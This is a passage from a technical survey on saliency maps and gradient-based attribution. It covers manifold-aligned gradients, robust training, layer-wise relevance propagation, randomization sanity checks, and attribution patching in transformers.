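The new method did best on both scores, but it took about 14 minutes per image, and Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals. Masking also moves the images off the manifold, which is the weakness of deletion tests described earlier. On a toy problem with two features, the nearest-neighbour version scored 0.531, compared with 0.520 for removing features and 0.487 for Integrated Gradients. Nobody has compared the two geodesic methods on the same task.

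### Counterfactual images

Another way to keep an explanation to the data is to show a realistic image that the network would classify differently. To create such a counterfactual, we map the original image to a code z, change z in small steps that raise the score of another class, and decode the result. The difference between the two images shows which realistic change affects the prediction.

These steps remove the normal component automatically. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f, and a small step along it moves the image in the direction

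J Jᵀ ∇f.

This direction is a combination of the columns of J, which are all tangent to the decoder's surface. Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, prove that a step in this direction matches a step of gradient descent on the manifold, apart from an error proportional to the square of the step size. Their experiments are on protein design, but they cite several earlier papers that used the approach for counterfactual explanations.

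However, the match depends on how the generative model scales each direction. Suppose an image can vary in two tangent directions, and the classifier's derivatives are 1 for the first and 5 for the second. If a unit change in the code moves the image by 1 in the first direction but only by 0.1 in the second, J Jᵀ multiplies the derivatives by 1 and 0.01, giving a step of (1, 0.05). A tangent projection would give (1, 5). The counterfactual therefore changes almost entirely in the first direction, although the classifier is five times as sensitive to the second.

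Backpropagating through every denoising step of a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) therefore uses the denoiser to estimate the clean image from the current noisy code in a single step, and takes the classifier's gradient from that estimate. A separate penalty keeps the code close to that of the original image. The method explains the classifier with counterfactual images rather than attributions.

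### What the generative model leaves out

Apart from the DNA correction, all the methods that keep explanations to the data rely on a model of the data, and that model can be wrong. If it omits a direction in which real images vary, the explanation omits it too. Consider again a medical classifier that relies on an image artefact, and suppose its gradient has a component of 3 along a sign of the disease and 4 along a scanner mark that appears in some of the images. Both directions are tangent to the real data manifold. But if an autoencoder blurs the mark away, the estimated tangent space contains only the first direction. The projected gradient then shows only the sign of the disease and hides the classifier's reliance on the mark, a fault that the explanation should reveal.

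The other methods can fail in the same way. A denoiser suppresses the mark if it varies less than the noise, and a generative model that can't generate the mark can't produce a counterfactual without it. Zaher and colleagues avoid a mismatch between the classifier and the manifold by training the classifier on reconstructed images. But if the mark is missing from the reconstructions, their classifier can't learn to use it, so its explanations give no information about a classifier trained on the original scans.

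Kharitenko and colleagues observed the effect of such errors in systems whose true behavior they could compute. They trained a diffusion model on recorded movements of a double pendulum and a simple car, and used it to search for control inputs that would make each system follow a given path. They then ran these inputs through the system's real equations. The model's result sometimes differed considerably from the true one during the search because the search had drifted off the manifold, but the search later recovered.

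A simple check is to compare the classifier's logit for the original image with its logit for the reconstruction. If the logit changes a lot, the reconstruction has probably lost something that the classifier uses. Even if the logit stays the same, the tangent space can be wrong, because a decoder can reproduce an image accurately and still have the wrong derivatives there.

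## Can a network be trained so that its gradients explain it?

Averaging and projection leave the network as it is and correct its gradient afterwards. Another approach is to train the network differently, so that its raw gradient needs no correction. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Adversarial training defends against these attacks by minimising the worst loss near each training input instead of the loss at the input itself:

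average over the data of max loss(x + δ, y), where δ is no longer than ε.

For each training input, the procedure searches for the worst δ by following the gradient of the loss for several steps, then updates the weights on the altered input.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the loss gradients of networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and a subset of ImageNet, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, but as a side effect of adversarial training, those of robust networks followed the edges of the objects. When they used a robust network's gradient to change an image much more than the training attacks did, the result often looked like a member of another class. The same procedure on an ordinary network only made the image noisier. They suggest that people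 ignore small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them too relies on features closer to the ones people use.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect outside adversarial training, in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients and found that they became considerably harder to fool.

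### Off-manifold sensitivity and tangent gradients

Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023: robust networks respond less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. To make this precise, add a vector u of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input x, and let u_off be the part of u normal to the manifold. The relative off-manifold sensitivity is

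ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

They prove that, as σ approaches zero, ρ approaches the normal component's share of the gradient's squared length. A network is therefore insensitive to small off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient is tangent to the manifold.

The proof approximates each change in the output to first order, f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f · u. The entries of u are independent and have variance σ², so the average of (∇f · u)² is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. Because u_off is perpendicular to the tangent component of the gradient, the average of (∇f · u_off)² is σ² times the squared length of the normal component. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ².

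For the two thermometers with gradient (5, 1), the normal component is (2, −2). The gradient's squared length is 26 and the normal component's is 8, so ρ is 8/26, or about 0.31.

The theorem holds for any differentiable function, however it was trained, so it can't explain why robust networks have gradients tangent to the data manifold. An explanation would have to show why robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity. The reason isn't obvious, because random noise and ordinary adversarial attacks don't distinguish between the two kinds of direction.

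### Penalising long gradients

The simplest form of robust training adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to the loss. The tangent and normal components are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into two parts:

loss + λ‖∇f‖² = (loss + λ‖tangent component‖²) + λ‖normal component‖².

The loss depends only on the outputs for real data. Shrinking the normal component leaves those outputs unchanged, so training can reduce that part of the penalty without raising the loss. Training can't shrink the tangent component to zero, because the network's output has to change along the manifold to separate the classes.

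Suppose again that the correct output rises by 6 per degree, and that the loss for the two thermometers is (w₁ + w₂ − 6)². Without a penalty, training can end at (5, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 6. Adding a penalty makes the weights equal at the minimum, which removes the normal component, but it also reduces their sum to 6/(1 + λ/2). For λ = 0.1 the weights are (2.86, 2.86), and the predictions are about 5 per cent too small. For λ = 2 they are (1.5, 1.5), and the model predicts half the correct rise.

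In a linear model, this penalty is the same as weight decay. Melamed and colleagues found that weight decay reduces sensitivity in directions normal to the data in small ReLU networks too. The penalty would also reveal the disguised loan classifier's reliance on gender, because the shortest gradient that leaves each applicant's score unchanged is the one tangent to the data, in which gender dominates.

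The argument is incomplete for deep networks because it relies on a network being able to change the normal component of its gradient without affecting the tangent component. On the cube-edge curve described earlier, a function of the first feature alone classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is normal to the curve on half of the curve. To remove that normal component, the network would have to become flat on those stretches and bend at every corner, which may be difficult for some architectures. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must reduce off-manifold sensitivity.

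Adversarial training also leaves the gradient of a single logit partly undetermined. The adversarial loss, like the ordinary one, depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change it. A penalty on the logits' own gradients would restrict that function. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, argues that robust gradients are hard to manipulate arbitrarily because the attack depends on them. This argument is reasonable for gradients of the loss or of a probability, but it doesn't cover the gradient of a single logit.

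### Weak, intermediate and excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their explanation on ResNet18 classifiers for CIFAR10. They used four kinds of robust training: a gradient penalty, a penalty on output changes under noise, training on noisy images, and adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and estimated 128 tangent directions per image with an autoencoder. All the methods gave a similar pattern, which they divide into three regimes:

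- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate, but off-manifold noise changes its output more than on-manifold noise does.
- **Intermediate robustness:** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients are the most recognisable. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime "Bayes-aligned", after the best classifier that the data allow.
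- **Excessive robustness:** On-manifold sensitivity falls too, accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less recognisable.

The thermometer model goes through the same stages as λ rises from 0 to 0.1 to 2. The drop in accuracy is good evidence for the argument that only the penalty's reduction of tangent sensitivity should lower accuracy.

It is harder to tell how closely the gradients aligned with the manifold in the intermediate regime, because the description of the noise is ambiguous, as noted earlier. If the on-manifold and off-manifold noise had the same length, the two sensitivities are equal when the tangent fraction is 0.20, the level for a random vector. If the noises were instead the tangent and normal parts of one random vector, the sensitivities are equal only when the tangent fraction reaches 0.71.

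Srinivas and colleagues measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the images' probability density. The score points towards more probable images, and a diffusion model's denoiser D estimates it as (D(x) − x)/σ². They rated the similarity between the input gradient and the score with a measure that compares another network's responses to the two and agrees well with human judgements. As robustness increased, the similarity rose, peaked in the intermediate regime and then fell. The same happened with ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

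They chose the score as a stand-in for the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody can compute for photographs. By Bayes' rule, if every class is equally common, that gradient is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

The right-hand side is the score for class y minus a weighted average of the scores for all classes. Anything the classes have in common, such as the texture of the sky, cancels in the subtraction but remains in the score for class y. A gradient can therefore resemble that score without resembling the best classifier's gradient.

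Another problem is that the main CIFAR10 comparison uses the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. This sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which is the part all the logits share. The shared part doesn't affect the probabilities, so the sum contains no information about how the network tells the classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they used a single logit instead, but its gradient also includes the shared part. The experiment is good evidence that robust networks learn what images look like, and much weaker evidence that their gradients explain individual predictions.

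### How much better is the alignment?

Bordt and colleagues measured the tangent fraction directly. On MNIST32, adversarial training raised its mean from 0.31 to 0.68. They report an improvement on every dataset they tested.

Adversarial training removes much of the normal component and raises the tangent component's share of the gradient's squared length from 10 to 46 per cent. For steps of equal length, a random tangent direction now changes the logit about nine times as much as a random normal direction. But a saliency map of the robust network still mixes the tangent and normal components in roughly equal amounts, even on a dataset that favours alignment.

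To increase alignment, Peng and colleagues continued training a face classifier with a second term in the objective that favours gradients in the tangent space, which they estimated with the decoder of an image generator. The table shows the original network and three versions with increasing alignment. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that uses the network's gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data.

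| Network | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53 | 77.92 |
| Version A | 0.253 | 94.92 | 79.68 |
| Version B | 0.339 | 93.75 | 80.76 |
| Version C | 0.406 | 91.80 | 69.72 |

Better alignment came with lower accuracy, which the simple argument about the normal component doesn't predict. Accuracy may fall because the estimated tangent space lacks directions that the classifier needs, so the extra term penalises useful sensitivity. Moderate alignment also made the reconstruction attack slightly more successful, so gradients that reveal more about the data can be a privacy risk.

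To save computation, Peng and colleagues aligned only the sum of the logits' gradients. They justified this with an inequality that is false in general. For example, if the first axis is the tangent direction, the gradients (1, 10) and (1, −10) each have a tangent fraction of 0.1, but their sum, (2, 0), has a fraction of 1. A network can also increase the alignment of the sum by adding the same function to every logit, which doesn't change its predictions.

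### Sparse gradients and the choice of attack

The kind of attack used in training affects the gradients the network learns. If an attacker can change the input by a vector of length ε, the largest change in a linear output is ε times the length of the gradient. If the attacker can instead change every pixel by up to ε, the largest change is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Penalising that sum tends to produce sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero or close to it.

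Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They analyse a close relative of adversarial training, combined with weight decay. As the data and the network grow and the attacks become weaker at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the smallest combination of average gradient size and network complexity among all classifiers with the lowest possible loss. If the attack limits the change to each pixel, the gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

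The experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, training against such attacks made gradients sparser. Training against attacks of limited length did not increase a measure of sparsity that ignores the gradient's overall size. Even weak attacks, which left accuracy close to that of ordinary training, had a clear effect.

However, a sparse gradient need not be tangent to the data. For the thermometers, the gradients (3, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 0) all have absolute values summing to 6, so this penalty alone doesn't favour the tangent gradient. If the second thermometer always showed 0.9 times the reading of the first, the smallest sum would put all the weight on the first, although both contain the same information. Enough weight decay would spread the weight again. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the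 input space, which excludes a thin manifold.

### Stable gradients from a larger learning rate

Robust training also makes gradients change less between neighbouring inputs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced normalised curvature, a measure of how quickly the gradient changes, more than a thousandfold. But both methods need extra backward passes at every training step.

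*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation: training with a larger learning rate. Implicit regularization is a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½aw², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. This shrinks w only if the curvature a is below 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 allows curvatures below 20, while 0.5 allows only those below 4. Large learning rates therefore push training away from sharply curved minima.

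This argument concerns curvature with respect to the weights, but an explanation depends on curvature with respect to the input. The first layer connects the two. If W is its weight matrix and δ is the signal that reaches it in the backward pass, the gradient with respect to the weights has length ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖, and the input gradient, Wᵀδ, has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖. Hence

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

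Small weight gradients therefore limit the size of the input gradient, unless W is large. Mehrpanah and colleagues use such bounds to argue that a larger learning rate lowers the expected input curvature. They assume that training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth, and a ratio related to ‖x‖/‖W‖ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

They trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette and attacked the gradients of the log-probability. They measured sensitivity (lower is better) as the largest distance between the original and attacked maps, after scaling both to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the output.

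| Training | ResNet50 accuracy (%) | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy (%) | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

The larger learning rate worked about as well as the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees, if we ignore the penalty for changing the output. Replacing ReLU units with smoother ones before training also reduced the ResNet50's sensitivity to 0.10, but its accuracy was only 75 per cent.

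The larger learning rate also raised accuracy by six points, which suggests that the ordinary networks were trained with too small a learning rate. Someone who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore gain less. The experiments cover only networks trained from scratch on fairly small datasets. For transformers, explanations based on attention weights often didn't benefit, and became more sensitive as the learning rate rose.

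A larger learning rate also doesn't solve the manifold problem. In the linear thermometer model, the normal component keeps its initial value at any step size, so the gradient is stable but still misleading.

### Explaining a different network

All these methods produce a new network, and its gradient describes that network, not the one it replaces. Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which the two networks rely on different features. The label is 1 or −1, and one strong feature equals it in 95 per cent of cases. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

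A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way exploits the weak features, and an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 can reverse nearly every prediction. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, so it is 95 per cent accurate and withstands any shift smaller than 1. Its gradient has one large entry, while the ordinary classifier's gradient has thousands of small ones and would look like noise on a map. Both gradients are correct, and the scattered one isn't an off-manifold artefact, because the weak features vary independently in the data. Someone who used the robust classifier's map to explain the ordinary classifier would miss the features that make it more accurate and easier to fool.

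Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that it lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 79.9 per cent on pictures of clothing, from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on Imagenette. The attacks on the first two datasets were about three times as strong as the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, so training with weaker attacks would probably have lowered accuracy less.

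In the same paper, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for images from the first two datasets. Their agreement that they trusted the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, and 3.14 for robust networks with an added layer that blurs the internal activations. The gradient's score on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness changed much less between the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks, from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR10. The students therefore placed more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate, based on maps that were hardly more faithful.

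## Do modified backward rules avoid the noise?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, unlike gradient averaging, and leaves the trained network unchanged, unlike robust training. In each layer, it replaces the ordinary derivative with a rule for distributing the prediction's score.

### The basic rule

LRP starts with the score at the output and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit divides the amount it receives, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. A small network without biases shows the computation:

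h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

At x = (1, 2), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 3 and the score is 5, so h₁ receives a relevance of 2 and h₂ a relevance of 3. x₁ contributed 3 to h₁ and x₂ contributed −2, which add up to 1, so x₁ gets 2 · 3/1 = 6 from h₁ and x₂ gets 2 · (−2)/1 = −4. x₁ contributed 1 to h₂ and x₂ contributed 2, so they get 1 and 2 from h₂. The totals are 7 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, which add up to the score.

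Input × Gradient gives the same numbers. The gradient is (2 · 3 + 1, 2 · (−1) + 1) = (7, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (7, −2).

The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases. Let aⱼ be the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ its weight into unit k in the next layer, and zₖ the sum of all contributions to k. The basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

Now write each relevance as an activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. If unit k is active, aₖ equals zₖ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, aₖ is zero and the term disappears. What remains is

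cⱼ = sum of wⱼₖcₖ over the active units k,

which is the chain rule. The factor is 1 at the output, so the factors further down are the derivatives of the score. Biases don't change this if the rule treats each bias as an extra input, though the biases then take part of the score.

The basic rule therefore has all the problems of Input × Gradient, including any noise in the gradient, and only a modified rule can do better.

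### Favouring positive contributions

The γ-rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ before computing the shares. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ become 6 and −2, so x₁ gets 2 · 6/4 = 3 and x₂ gets −1. As γ grows without limit, the shares of negative contributions approach zero.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (γ = 0) | 7 | −2 |
| γ = 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 2 |

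This reduces noise, for example when x₂ rises from 2.99 to 3.01 while x₁ stays at 1. The score is 4.01 at both points, but h₁ switches off in between. Under the basic rule, the attributions jump from (7, −2.99) to (1, 3.01). With γ = 1, they move only from (1.04, 2.97) to (1, 3.01).

The γ-rule removes the jump by changing the denominator. Just before h₁ switches off, it has almost no relevance to redistribute. The basic rule divides this small amount by the equally small value of h₁, so the result does not approach zero. With γ = 1 the denominator is about 3, so the result does approach zero. Samek and colleagues therefore describe the γ-rule as a smooth variant of the chain rule. Its factor rises gradually from 0 at a ReLU unit's threshold, where an ordinary derivative switches between 0 and 1.

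The modified rules give smoother explanations, but they can get the sign of an input's contribution wrong. At x = (1, 2), setting x₂ to zero would raise the score from 5 to 7, so x₂ counts against the prediction. The basic rule correctly gives x₂ a value of −2, while both modified rules give it a positive value. For x₁, however, the positive-only rule correctly gives 3, the amount the score falls when x₁ is removed, while the basic rule gives 7.

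The modified rules also don't address the data manifold, because they don't depend on where the data lie. When the disguised loan classifier gives the man with an income of 0.5 a score of 0.95, the positive-only rule assigns 0.946 of that score to income and 0.004 to gender.

### The evidence in favour

Samek, Montavon and colleagues, who include developers of LRP, argue that LRP builds the smoothing of SmoothGrad into a single backward pass. They recommend the γ-rule for the lower convolutional layers and rules closer to the basic one elsewhere. In their comparison on VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second and Integrated Gradients produced 5.8. They also use compressed size to measure how easily people can read a map, and the LRP maps took 1,828 bytes compared with 5,795 for Integrated Gradients. A smaller size doesn't show that a map is informative, however, since a blank map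 would be smaller still.

Samek and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels first and filled the gaps by inpainting. With the Integrated Gradients ranking, the score fell fastest at first and then levelled off. In one example, an image of a dog lost most of its score after 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, although it still looked almost intact. They conclude that removing pixels in this order had in effect created an adversarial example, while following the LRP ranking steadily removed whole features.

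This is a good argument for LRP if the aim is to find the complete pattern that the network recognises. But Integrated Gradients did well at describing the network's sensitivity, because the network does depend on those few pixels. The tests also don't compare the maps of neighbouring images, which would show directly whether LRP reduces the effects of shattering.

### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. One method it tested was guided backpropagation, which sets negative values in the backward pass to zero at each ReLU.

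The raw gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. In their test on VGG-16, guided backpropagation still gave identical maps after they scrambled the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

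When Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network's layers, a bird's outline remained visible in the Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps, because both methods multiply by the image. But the correlation between the signed attributions before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. Someone judging these maps by eye could therefore mistake the map of a partly random network for a real explanation.

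Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The raw gradients differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

### Why positive-only rules ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to LRP and several related methods, using 200 images for each network. With the positive-only rule, the map for a randomly chosen class was almost identical to the map for the correct one. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

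They trace this to a property of matrices without negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, it spreads over three layers as

(1, 0) → (0.6, 0.4) → (0.52, 0.48) → (0.504, 0.496).

Relevance that starts in the right unit ends at (0.496, 0.504). The class being explained determines only where the relevance starts, so after a few layers it hardly affects the map. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of such matrices generally converge to a matrix that maps every starting vector to the same direction. In simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast.

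Negative shares keep the starting point visible, but they also let noise build up. If each unit passes 1.5 times its relevance to the unit below it and −0.5 times to the other, three layers turn (1, 0) into (4.5, −3.5) and (0, 1) into (−3.5, 4.5). The two results are still different, but the numbers grow and increasingly cancel each other, which creates the noise. Sixt and colleagues saw both effects in VGG-16. When an LRP rule gave negative contributions a large weight, its maps depended more on the class but were noisy, because the negative contributions that carry the class information also make the maps noisy.

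The positive-only rule thus produces explanations that differ too little between classes, whereas shattered gradients differ too much between similar inputs.

A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the class then affected which areas of the map were strong, but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, the convergence remained. The theorem doesn't cover the γ-rule with a moderate γ, because some of its shares are still negative. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, passed the tests. It propagates differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed the tests too.

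### Replies to the tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the use of randomization tests to evaluate explanations. One limitation is clear from the tests' design, since random numbers computed from a network's weights would change completely whenever the weights did, and so would pass without explaining anything. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement. Failing still counts against a method, but a noisy method doesn't deserve a higher rank merely because its maps change more.

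In another reply, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. It also notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations. On this reading, a map can show that information from a watermark reaches the output, but not whether the watermark counts for the cat or for the dog.

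Sixt and colleagues also concede that a map that ignores the last layers may be good enough for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence. They add that few people may have noticed the problem because most standard images contain only one object. Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules among the choices a paper must report for readers to be able to interpret its attributions.

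### Normalization and attention

Most language models and many image classifiers are now transformers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one per piece of text or image patch. Attention layers mix the vectors, using weights that a softmax computes from the vectors. Normalization layers rescale each vector, and smooth activation functions such as GELU usually replace ReLU. The path-counting argument for shattering relies on ReLU units switching on and off, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers.

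Normalization causes a different problem. Take a layer that divides a vector by its length, and let the output be the first entry of the result:

f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²).

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so Input × Gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384. These always add up to zero, because scaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. This is a form of saturation. The derivative is correct, but it doesn't account for the output of 0.6.

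The usual LRP rule treats the length as a constant, so the function becomes x₁/5 and the attributions are 0.6 and 0. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule and adds others for attention. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. For a product a · b, Input × Gradient attributes the full product to each factor, counting it twice. AttnLRP attributes half to each. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns no attribution to whatever determined them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks.

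Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing parts of the input with zeros. Their score is the result of removing the least relevant parts first minus the result of removing the most relevant parts first, so higher is better.

| Attribution | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
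| CP-LRP without the γ-rule | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

The gains in the two columns seem to have different causes. In the vision transformer, most of the improvement over CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which dampens conflicting contributions in linear layers. We would expect this if the gradient is noisy. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to shattering, although they did not compare gradients at neighbouring images. In the language model, they saw no noise and did not use the γ-rule. The large gains there come from how the method treats normalization, attention and activation functions, so they are not evidence of shattering.

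The scores share the usual weakness of deletion tests, and the γ-rule needs tuning for each model and dataset.

Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product also makes attributions depend on how the network groups its multiplications. If a network computes a · b · c as (a · b) · c, then c gets half the relevance and a gets a quarter. If it computes a · (b · c), these shares are reversed, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. It also reports that LRP agreed better with the effect of leaving out one input at a time when relevance bypassed the softmax, as in CP-LRP.

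### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal components produce a behaviour. To test this with activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and record how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so testing them all takes a lot of compute in a large model.

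Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient.

This is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two activations. In the normalization example, replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) raises the output from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4, but the estimate is 0.128 · 2 + (−0.096) · (−4) = 0.64. For a step 1 per cent as long, the estimate and the true change are both 0.0064. The gradient is correct here, but the full step is too large for the estimate to be accurate. A shattered gradient would give wrong estimates even for much shorter steps.

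In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient in this formula with the corresponding LRP factor. They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts such as "When Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true effects for five of their eight models. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output, and MLP blocks are the layers between the attention layers.

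| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

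RelP was better in almost every case, and for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large it turned a useless estimate into a very good one. The result is much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where a correlation between 0.55 and 0.62 accounts for only 30 to 39 per cent of the variation in the true effects. All these numbers come from one simple task.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give noisy gradients as part of their motivation and cite the work on shattering. But they used the basic rule for all linear layers and never the γ-rule, so the improvement can't come from damping conflicting contributions in those layers. It must come from the rules for normalization, activation functions and, in two model families, products. Nanda also attributes the failure of attribution patching in the residual stream to large activations and normalization.

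The example shows why the normalization rule can help. Treating the length as a constant predicts a change of (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4 when (5, 0) replaces (3, 4), which is correct because both vectors have length 5. If (6, 8) replaced (3, 4) instead, the output wouldn't change. The gradient would predict this correctly, but the rule would predict a change of 0.6. The rule therefore suits replacements that change a vector's direction more than its length, as swapping one name for another probably does.

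Another way to handle large steps is to average the gradient over the step, as Integrated Gradients does. On a subject-verb agreement task, Integrated Gradients with ten integration steps identified groups of components about as faithfully as RelP did, but it required more computation.

### Dropping part of the gradient

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. It writes each layer as L(x) · x plus a constant, where L(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is L(x) plus a term for how L changes with x. DAVE keeps L(x) and drops the other term, because a small ripple in L can have a very large derivative.

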